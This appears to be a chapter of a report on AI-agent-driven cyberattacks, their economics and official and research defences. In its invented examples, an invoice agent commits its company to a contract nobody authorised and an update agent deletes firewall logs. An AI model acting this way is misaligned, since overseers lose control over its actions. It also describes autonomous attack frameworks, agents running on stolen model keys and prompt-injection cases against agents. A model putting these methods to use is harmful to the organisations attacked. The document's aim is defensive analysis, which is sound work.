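CyberStrikeAI, another open-source testing tool, divides an attack among 44 agents. Attackers used it in October 2026 against organisations mostly in Japan. The security company TrendAI found one of the attackers' servers exposed on the internet and examined its contents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that the server held files on at least 19 identifiable organisations, at least 16 of them Japanese. Each file had a report in the same format and an index of evidence.

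Those 19 organisations had undergone "validation activity", meaning that the agents had tested whether suspected weaknesses were real. This doesn't establish that the attackers broke into all of them. The framework produced a uniform, organised report on each target, whereas a person working alone might keep rough notes on a few.

TrendAI examined two other operations against Japan that relied much more on people. In one, a person led the attack and used a language model to speed up planning and write tools. In the other, an experienced operator ran an estimated six campaigns between January and October without a team of agents, using AI only to help develop tools and scripts.

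### How common the attacks have become

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. As recently as 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

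CISA reported at the end of November that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these frameworks. The victims included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. A spokesperson wouldn't tell Greig how many of the victims were federal agencies (*CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026).

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to AI-driven attack frameworks in general. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described worldwide campaigns since at least October and added law enforcement to the list of targets. It did not name any victims or give the number of incidents.

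CISA's warning is the strongest evidence here because it is based on incidents the agency handled itself. The FBI's November notice relies heavily on research by security companies, and the agencies also cite one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent findings would be. It's also unclear how much of the rise is due to investigators getting better at recognizing ARTEX. An investigator who saw a burst of automated scanning in June had no reason to suspect ARTEX, but would have suspected it immediately in November.

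Still, Britain, Switzerland, Italy and the United States reported cases of their own within about a week, which better recognition alone probably doesn't explain.

### Old weaknesses, tried everywhere

The same agencies doubt that the frameworks give attackers new capabilities. CISA wrote that they change neither the techniques attackers use nor the vulnerabilities they target. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC saw attackers exploit only familiar weaknesses, with tools that gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. These weaknesses included passwords and keys left in stored code, missing or default logins, and badly configured systems. The NCSC believes ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen.

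Despite the headline *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026), people may have known about the flaws for years. Weaponising a flaw means turning it into a working attack, whether or not the flaw is new.

Old weaknesses can do more damage when attackers look for them in more places. TrendAI made the same point when it wrote that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". Suppose one organisation in 50 has a usable gap. A person with time to test ten organisations will find nothing 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Agents that test 500 will find about ten gaps, even if they test each organisation no better than the person does.

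Agents can also search each organisation more thoroughly. In *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec describes frameworks that get results through the number and breadth of their attempts, including follow-up requests. The FBI found that ARTEX is especially good at locating neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and connections to other companies' products.

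In December the FBI added that AI-driven attacks quickly link several minor mistakes to gain administrative control. At Tarn Kettles, these might be a forgotten supplier page, a key in an old file and an account with more rights than it needs. A security team that ranks problems by severity could put all three near the bottom of its list. An agent can keep looking for a way to connect them after a human attacker might have given up.

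### Noise and speed

Agents that try so many things leave a lot of evidence, which the NCSC considers an advantage for defenders because it makes current frameworks easy to detect. However, the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be built for stealth. The FBI also says that ARTEX's traffic may set off alerts.

Italy's national incident response team described attacks in which each action, taken alone, looked like normal traffic. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a single request to read a customer's record looks ordinary even when it is part of an abnormal burst of 5,000 requests in a minute.

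Detection helps only if somebody acts on it in time. If an alert comes *d* minutes after the attack starts, people need *r* minutes to respond, and the attacker needs *a* minutes to get administrator rights, the defenders prevent that only when

d + r < a

The fastest reported ARTEX intrusions took less than three hours. If one began at Tarn Kettles at 11 p.m. and triggered an alert 20 minutes later, someone would have to respond before 2 a.m. An employee who read the alert at 8 a.m. would be at least six hours too late. The FBI makes the same argument without giving figures, and the Italian team saw agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours.

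### What people still do

The attacks still need people. ThreatRoundup reports that The Hacker News found that people pick the targets and supervise the work. The FBI's November notice suggests lighter supervision, with minimal human interaction after the user sets the objective. CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief, also described operations with minimal human intervention. In GTG-1002's campaign, by contrast, a person approved each move from reconnaissance to break-in.

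In all of these accounts, a person chooses the attack's goal. They differ on how closely anyone monitors the attack afterwards, which probably varies between attackers, as it did in TrendAI's three cases.

The FBI also believes that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks. That seems likely, because users can describe a goal in ordinary words. But the ConnectWise attack is poor evidence for it, since Microsoft attributes that campaign to a group aligned with the Chinese state. That group presumably already had skilled people and used ARTEX to save time.

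### Credentials and computing power as targets

In its December notice, the FBI warned that attackers are hijacking the accounts and access tokens that programs use, because activity through them blends into normal business. An attack framework that finds an orchestration layer's token can try it immediately, before anyone notices the theft.

Some attackers want AI systems for their computing power as well as their data. In the human-led Japanese case, which lasted 24 days in August and September, TrendAI found that the campaign was also designed to target AI workflow platforms and services that run models. The attackers wanted large amounts of model use at low cost.

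Amazon found attackers with links to China doing something similar through ARTEX. Their agents stole credentials for AI models on a large scale, and the attackers used the stolen keys to run the models that searched for more. The activist and the ShinyHunters affiliates had also run their agents on stolen keys, but the operation Amazon found had become self-sustaining.

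## What an AI-run attack costs, and whom cheaper attacks favour

Attackers with stolen keys run their agents at somebody else's expense, but other attackers have to pay for a model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of these costs. It tests how well models can attack simulated networks, called *cyber ranges*, without human help.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

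AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, and recent models were still making progress when they reached that limit.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match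 frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 later came close to completing the whole simulation.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, puts the cost of a full-length attempt at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, modify and run. AISI used the developers' list prices, so an attacker might pay more or less.

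The cheaper models also achieved less. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

A real company would be harder to attack than The Last Ones, which has no defenders watching the network and none of the security software they would use. The model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. It also starts inside the network, so the price leaves out the cost of getting in. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

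The newest models have solved a harder test range, Zero Energy, which AISI built with stronger security controls and no deliberate route to a break-in. The models had to find weaknesses that its designers hadn't planted. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such work, so the public versions should be less helpful with it.

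Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. This is sensible advice for any company that had relied on the limits of The Last Ones, because models can now break into some systems that are not "small and weakly defended".

### Ten professionals against a team of agents

A test on a live network avoids some of the problems with simulations. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professional testers and several AI systems look for weaknesses in a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers built one of the systems, ARTEMIS (unrelated to ARTEX). In ARTEMIS, a supervisor assigns work to as many as eight sub-agents at a time, and a separate component checks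 their findings before submission.

The researchers tested two versions of ARTEMIS. One used several companies' models, with Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents, and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The other used only GPT-5 and beat five professionals. Each version submitted 11 findings, of which 82% were valid for the first version and 55% for the second. Eight of the ten professionals made no false reports.

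Much of the result came from coordination. GPT-5 beat five professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two when run in OpenAI's Codex and none when run in CyAgent, a simpler program. But on a set of short security puzzles, ARTEMIS gave GPT-5 no significant advantage over CyAgent. Lin and colleagues conclude that their software helped the model plan and keep working across a large network, but added no knowledge of security. When a scan found something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately started a sub-agent to investigate it, whereas one of the professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

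ARTEMIS also made mistakes that a person would easily avoid. It reported failed logins as successful because it misread the page the server returned. It struggled with anything that needed a mouse and a screen, so it missed a serious weakness that 80% of the professionals found. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its page.

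ARTEMIS's second place and its cost of $18 an hour belong to different versions, though the paper's summary gives one after the other and compares the $18 with $60 for a professional. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as a professional. The $18 version was the one with five false findings out of 11.

Lin and colleagues ran each version for 16 hours but scored only the first 10, to match the professionals' time. The costs below assume that the agents' spending was even over the 16 hours. The last column adds the cost of having a professional check each finding, assuming for illustration that each check takes an hour.

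| | Cost of ten hours | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding | With an hour to check each one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $182 | 6 of 11 | $30 | $140 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | $590 | 9 of 11 | $66 | $139 |
| Average professional | $600 | 6.9 of 7.1 | $87 | $149 |

The GPT-5 version costs a little over a third as much as a professional before anyone checks its work, and almost the same once checking is included. The last column shows how much the comparison depends on people's time, which a model's hourly price leaves out. It isn't a forecast, because checking might take five minutes for some findings and a day for others. The table also counts every finding equally, although some were far more serious than others.

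The university's IT staff knew about the experiment and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, which made the task easier for everyone. The experiment was also shorter than real tests, which usually last one or two weeks, and ten people are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The models are now more than a year old, so the results are more useful as an example of how to compare costs than as an estimate of what an attack costs in December 2026.

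### The cost of one success

A price per attempt has little meaning without a success rate. Suppose that each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the first success comes on attempt *k* is (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹*p*, so the average number of attempts needed is

Σ k (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ p = 1/p, over k = 1, 2, 3, …

and the expected cost of one success is

C = c / p

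The later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six attempts out of ten, up from three in ten for the earlier one. This cuts the average number of attempts an attacker needs for one success from 3.3 to 1.7. AISI gave no price per attempt, but if it was the same for both versions, the average cost of a success fell by half.

Opus 4.6 failed in all ten attempts, at a published price of $85 each. Those results are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26% (the 95% limit). At that rate, a success would cost about $330 on average. The true rate could also be zero, in which case no amount of money would be enough.

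Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, so if every attempt cost $50, one success would cost between $50 and $64 on average.

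The fastest attempt probably cost less than most, though. If the average attempt cost twice as much, the range would be $100 to $128, which is still very little for taking over a hardened network. The conclusion would hold even if the price were off by much more.

The $20 cost of CodeWall's break-in at McKinsey can't be used in the formula because it covers one success, with no count of failed attempts. Cheap successes attract publicity, and a company that had also tried 50 other targets and failed would have little reason to publish what those attempts cost.

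The formula also assumes that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one harder. That is true on a range, where AISI can start again with a fresh copy of the network, but a real victim may notice the first attempt and close the gap. An earlier attempt can also make the next one easier. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had already made in the same system. A company that doesn't fully clean up after a break-in may therefore be cheaper to attack the second time.

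### What the formula leaves out

A criminal needs more than a successful break-in. Somebody has to choose the target, supervise the agents, and turn the access into money by selling data or demanding a ransom. The criminal may also get caught. Let *h* be the cost of people's time per attempt, *r* the expected cost of getting caught per attempt, and *m* the cost of making money from each success. The attack pays only if the victim is worth more than

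V = (c + h + r) / p + m

Suppose that one attempt in 50 succeeds. A person who spends 20 hours on each attempt at $60 an hour pays $1,200 a time, or $60,000 per success. Agents that cost $50 per attempt and need 15 minutes of supervision cost $65 a time, or $3,250 per success. If making money from a victim costs another $5,000 either way, and the risk of getting caught is ignored, the thresholds are:

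| | Person | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $1,200 | $65 |
| Attempts per success | 50 | 50 |
| Break-in | $60,000 | $3,250 |
| Making money from it | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Victim must be worth more than | $65,000 | $8,250 |

The break-in has become about 18 times cheaper, but the whole crime is only eight times cheaper. That is still enough to make a firm like Tarn Kettles, which might yield $20,000, worth attacking when it wasn't before. This is the argument for expecting more attacks on small organisations.

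Once agents are this cheap, further price cuts make little difference. If the criminal in the example steals access to models, the threshold falls from $8,250 to $5,750, nearly all of which is the $5,000 cost of making money from the attack. Criminals can already get close to that lower threshold. Martin reports that the NCSC attributes attackers' lower costs largely to freely available frameworks, used with cheap open models or illegal resellers of model access. A tool that automated ransom negotiations would now lower the threshold more than a cheaper model would.

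An attack may also take more than 15 minutes of people's time. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that, according to early users, much depends on how well people direct the models and check their output. Those users were defending their own software, but an attacker with a list of doubtful findings has to do the same work. The risk of getting caught is harder to estimate. Noisy agents may raise it, but an attacker in a country that doesn't prosecute such crimes can almost ignore it.

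The calculation applies better to thieves than to spies. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. A foreign intelligence service has no use for a kettle seller's records, however little they cost to steal, unless the seller supplies someone the service wants to watch.

### Are smaller organisations being attacked more?

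If the argument is right, small organisations should make up a growing share of victims, but the public evidence can't yet confirm this. The warnings from the NCSC, CISA and the FBI describe victims mainly by sector and country, and don't compare large and small ones over time. In the known cases, attackers tried many organisations at once, such as the lone activist with 42 targets, but several of the best-documented victims were banks and public bodies.

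The number of small victims could also rise for reasons other than cheaper attacks. An attack on a supplier such as ConnectWise can reach its small customers regardless of what it would cost to attack each one separately. Small firms are also less likely to notice or report a break-in, so a new reporting rule could increase the number of recorded attacks even if the actual number hadn't changed. A fair test would compare the same kind of victim under the same reporting rules before and after cheap agents became available, and would exclude attacks that came through a supplier.

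Security companies' statistics on "AI-linked" attacks need particular care. The term can cover anything from a scam email that a model helped to write to a break-in run by agents, and only the break-in is closely related to the costs above. Each company sees mainly its own customers, who are not a typical sample, and sells protection from the attacks it counts. As with ARTEX, better recognition may also explain part of any increase. The figures may still be accurate, but a percentage can't show that cheap agents have changed who gets attacked unless the company defines the term and keeps the sample constant.

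The total number of attacks is a little easier to track. In May 2026, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) found that the feared surge in hacking had not appeared a month after Mythos's release. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that on 3 November officials had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws software makers were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

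Those last two statements may both be right, because the attacks behind the November rise used old weaknesses, while the comparison at the start of the month concerned newly discovered software flaws. Attackers seem to have used cheap agents on the easiest targets first. The cost formula would predict this, because old weaknesses have a high *p* and a very low *c*.

### Why attackers may gain first

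Defenders can buy the same models at the same price, so cheaper agents don't automatically favour either side. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, Martin reports. He expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up.

If an attacker's agent crashes a server at a company like Tarn Kettles, the attacker loses one target out of thousands. If the company's own agent crashes the server while repairing it, nobody can buy a kettle until someone fixes it. The company therefore wants a person to approve each repair, so repairs may have to wait while that person does other work.

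Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned in November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. He blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, which attackers can now find and exploit at a much larger scale.

The NCSC had already warned that better defence would also bring a *patch wave*, a rush of urgent software updates as AI uncovers flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. On 1 May its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for one. He thought skilled people with AI tools were making exploitation at scale more likely, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Computer Weekly reports that he expected a "forced correction" across open-source software, commercial software and online services.

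Software makers are already releasing fixes in large numbers. Horne said in November that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. These fixes help only the customers who install them, and they can put other customers at greater risk because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw.

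If a company can test and install 40 updates a month but receives 60, its backlog grows by 20 every month, even if every supplier has done its job. Cheap scanning makes this worse unless the company also finds a cheaper way to install updates.

### The case for defenders

The strongest evidence that defenders can benefit comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations Mythos Preview to secure their own software before others could use it. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public results in June 2026. It distinguished finding a flaw from building a working attack on a known flaw, two abilities that much of the coverage had treated as one.

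To measure how well models build attacks, the group combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in model credits, and spending far more on searching should uncover more flaws. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Nobody knows how much of the increase came from a higher *p* in the cost formula and how much from more attempts.

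One of the harder tests was curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and made four false reports. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems better than earlier tools.

Epoch AI thought the practical gain might be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Going by the ARTEMIS figures, eliminating false reports from the GPT-5 version would have cut the cost of each valid finding, including checking, from $140 to about $90, with no change in the price of the model. Defenders benefit especially from fewer false reports, because they have to assess everything a scan flags, while an attacker can stop at the first flaw that works.

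Some users did report saving a lot of time. Palo Alto Networks said that Mythos Preview and similar models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks, though it sells AI security products. AISI ran a range of models against a test copy of its own research platform for two weeks and found and fixed several real problems, which it had the staff to do. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which AISI wrote with the NCSC, recommends using AI to strengthen systems and detect threats, so even officials who expect attackers to benefit first think AI can help defenders too.

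### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders also have advantages over attackers. They can read their own source code, scan from inside the network without hiding, and repeat the scan as often as they like. A supplier that fixes a flaw can protect thousands of customers at once. Whether these advantages are enough depends on what happens after the scan.

Imagine a system with ten flaws and a scanner that finds each one with probability ½. The defender runs *k* scans and fixes everything they find, and then an attacker runs the same scanner once. Each flaw is still there with probability (½)ᵏ, so the chance that the attacker finds at least one is

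1 − (1 − ½ × (½)ᵏ)¹⁰

If the defender never scans, the attacker almost always finds something. The chance is 94% after the defender has scanned once, 48% after three scans, and 15% after five. Cheap scanning therefore favours defenders, provided they scan first and often.

If the company can never fix half of its flaws, perhaps because the repairs would break something or the machines are too old, the attacker's chance after five scans is 97%. The company then knows about nearly every flaw, but is less safe than it would be after one scan with complete repairs.

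The formula treats scans as independent. If both sides use the same AI model and it tends to miss the same flaws, the defender does better than the formula predicts, because the attacker will probably miss them too. If the attacker has a newer model, the defender does worse. This is a good reason to give defenders early access to new models, as Glasswing did, and it makes the length of their head start important.

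In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in 2025. Once a model's weights are public, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can withdraw it. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a June warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that governments can no longer keep advanced AI abilities from malicious users.

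A large software company can scan and repair its main products in a few months, but some hospitals and factories can replace old equipment only every ten years. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in such legacy technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The owners already know about many of those flaws, so cheaper scans won't help them much.

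Cheap attacks therefore seem likely to favour attackers for now, mainly against organisations that are slow to fix their systems. If Tarn Kettles rents most of its software, its suppliers install the updates, so it may be better off than a larger company with its own ageing servers. But it still has to manage the tokens and permissions it gives its agents.

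## What official guidance and research propose as defences

Six government agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC and partners, 2026), on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). They include the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), CISA and the UK's NCSC. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, such as dropping a process that has little value.

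The UK also issued a shorter version. Its test, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, is that an agent isn't ready for use if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. The organisation should also decide in advance who owns the agent, who approves its access and who can stop it.

### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with an invented example.

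| Risk | What goes wrong | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs | An intruder who controls a minor tool gains a procurement agent's rights and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions once and never again | An agent relies on approvals stored at start-up, and an intruder moves from support tickets to billing and refunds |
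| Behaviour | An agent does something its designers didn't intend | An update agent deletes firewall logs because a user outside the IT group asked it to |
| Structure | A fault spreads between connected agents | Agents accept each other's invented results, and one then picks a malicious outside tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment wrongly, and their separate logs don't show which one made the mistake |

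Taken literally, the limit to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks excludes much of what companies already use agents for, including insurance claims and medical diagnostics. The records agent at Tarn Kettles would probably be excluded too, because it handles customers' home addresses. But the agencies don't define "low-risk" exactly, and much of their advice concerns agents that can take high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks. They also concede that gaps in current tests make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

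OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, released a similar list for AI agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) covers ten risks: goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

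The two lists largely overlap, but OWASP has separate entries for memory poisoning and misplaced human trust, both of which the agencies barely discuss, while the agencies treat accountability as a risk in itself. OWASP also names a known exploit or incident for six of its ten entries.

Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, and OWASP's work on agents ranked first with 65.3% coverage. The researchers seem to have scored each threat from 1 to 3, so even the top result would be an average of about 1.96, just under the 2 they considered the minimum.

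### Credentials for one task

The refund agent at Tarn Kettles has a single token that works for any order, up to £200 at a time. The agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity and keys, rejecting any agent not listed in a central register, checking permissions again at each request, and using credentials that expire when the job is done.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, describes a way to issue such credentials:

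1. When work begins, the system creates a task token that records who or what started the task, which agent is running it and what it is for.
2. When the agent needs another system, it exchanges the task token for a short-lived credential that covers one resource and one action.
3. The other system checks that credential against the request before it acts.

For the cracked kettle, the credential might allow one refund of up to £38 on one order during the next ten minutes. A thief who copied it at a random moment in that period would have five minutes on average to use it, and could use it only for that refund.

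If a model reads the order number and the amount in the email, and the system issues whatever credential the model requests, the person who wrote the email sets those limits. Tarn Kettles therefore needs conventional code that looks up the order and checks who placed it. OpenAI says more generally that outside text should never be enough to authorise a consequential action.

OpenAI also warns that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate steps. A token the agent has already passed to another service may keep working after the agent stops, and an agent may continue work in progress after it loses a token.

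Dividing agents into separate teams, as AppOmni recommended to ServiceNow's customers, limits which other agents a prompt injection can exploit. The agencies suggest separate roles for coordinating, reading and acting, with strict controls on what passes between them. At Tarn Kettles, those controls would have to cover the shared case notes as well as direct messages.

### Approvals, prompts, memory and logs

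A credential can't settle every question of authority. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that renews a lapsing software subscription so that it can keep processing invoices. The company's rules allow both the supplier and the amount, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract.

The agencies recommend human approval for decisions like that. They want the system's designers, rather than the agent, to choose which actions need approval, based on where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse. OpenAI advises putting each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, if the payment system itself holds every refund above £50 until an employee approves it, a misled agent can't skip the approval.

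For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree. The OpenClaw experiment is a reason for caution, because seven agents deciding by majority vote failed more often than one agent did.

System prompts change rarely, so a company can protect them much as it protects program code. It can keep approved versions where the application can't edit them and compute a fingerprint of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The application then refuses any prompt whose fingerprint doesn't match. The agencies recommend such integrity checks, along with a way to restore earlier versions. At McKinsey, this check would have blocked an altered prompt as long as the fingerprints were stored outside the database that CodeWall reached.

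Memory is harder to protect because agents add to it all day. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) recommends isolating it and validating entries before saving them. A fingerprint can prove that nobody has changed an entry since an agent saved it, but not that the entry was true. Recording where each entry came from helps more. If a line in the case notes is labelled "customer's email", the refund agent's software can refuse to treat it as company policy. Staff who find a false line can also trace and delete any later notes based on it.

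Good logs do the same for actions. For the £38 refund, they would connect the customer's email to the task, the agent, the credential, any approval and the payment. The agencies advise preventing agents from writing to these logs and requiring human review before any are deleted. They also warn that agents produce so much repetitive material that the useful parts are hard to find.

### The Rule of Two

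Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from the assumption that nobody can yet detect prompt injection reliably. It lists three properties and allows an agent no more than two of them in a session:

- **A:** the agent processes input that an untrusted person could have written.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

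To steal data by prompt injection, an attacker needs an agent that reads the attacker's text, has access to data worth stealing and can send that data out. If a task requires all three capabilities, Meta recommends either human approval of the agent's actions or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's email and writes replies. Without A, it opens only messages from trusted senders. Without B, it works in a test environment with no real data, so an injection can do no serious harm. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or must wait for the user to check each draft. A customer service assistant has to read strangers' emails and look up their orders, so in practice C is the only one it can give up.

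The rule is easy to apply but depends on correctly judging which input is untrusted. The ServiceNow attack began with a support ticket from a low-privileged user, which a company might consider safe because it came from inside its own system. The coding agent in Meta's example avoids this mistake by filtering material by author.

An agent can switch between permitted combinations during a session. It might browse the web with no access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. It can't regain that ability in the same session, because the web pages it read are still in its history.

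Meta wrote the rule for a single agent, but a group of agents can have all three properties even when each agent has only two. Suppose one agent reads emails (A) and customer records (B), and passes a request to another that can see the accounts (B) and make payments (C). An email can now trigger a payment. A company with several agents should therefore count properties across each agent x's whole reach, D(x). If q(y) is the set of properties agent y has, then for every agent x, the union of q(y) over all y in D(x) should contain at most two of the three properties.

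Meta doesn't present the rule as a complete defence. An agent that obeys it can still make mistakes or give a user false information, as happened with the forged records in Wang and Mannby's tests.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, the two-model defence that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets one agent keep all three properties and instead controls how data moves between them. Conventional software called the *interpreter* runs the planning model's program and passes data between the steps. If Tarn Kettles used CaMeL to handle refund requests, the interpreter would do three things:

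1. When the second model extracts an order number from the email, the interpreter stores it without showing it to the planning model.
2. It labels every value with its sources and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.
3. Before each tool call, it compares the labels with the company's security policy and blocks any call that breaks it.

The email can't add a step to the plan, but its sender can supply somebody else's order number, and the plan will refund the wrong order. Only the labels and the policy can prevent that, for example by requiring that the order belong to the sender.

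*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL with and without these policy checks. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5, probably because these attacks changed the data but not the plan. CaMeL blocked every attack when the checks were on, but it completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

No design of this kind can protect a user who tells an agent to read a file and do exactly what it says, because the user has chosen to let the file's author instruct the agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* compares four separately developed systems and finds that the same few cases, including this one, cause problems for all of them.

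### What CaMeL gives up

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on ordinary tasks as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. In later tests reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), however, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, though none of 629 attacks got past it. SecureClaw, the rival design that the paper introduces, completed 59 but did not stop every attack.

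The SecureClaw researchers had a stake in that comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it. Documentation also matters, because CaMeL's planning model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, and so needs an exact description of the format. Peters-Gill and colleagues added these descriptions to all their tools and found a smaller loss.

Their multi-agent version, *multi-CaMeL*, stopped every attack in their tests by splitting each request between agents into an instruction and a sealed package of data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never receives the package's contents. In the attack on the job applicants' details, the notification agent would have received the instruction to send Julie the enclosed summary, and the command hidden in the summary couldn't have changed the agent's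 plan.

The researchers measured the loss of usefulness with five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks:

| Drop in tasks completed, in percentage points | All five models | The two strongest (Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own CaMeL | 21.6 | 13.4 |
| Extra drop with multi-CaMeL | 3.2 | 0.85 |
| Total | 24.8 | 14.25 |

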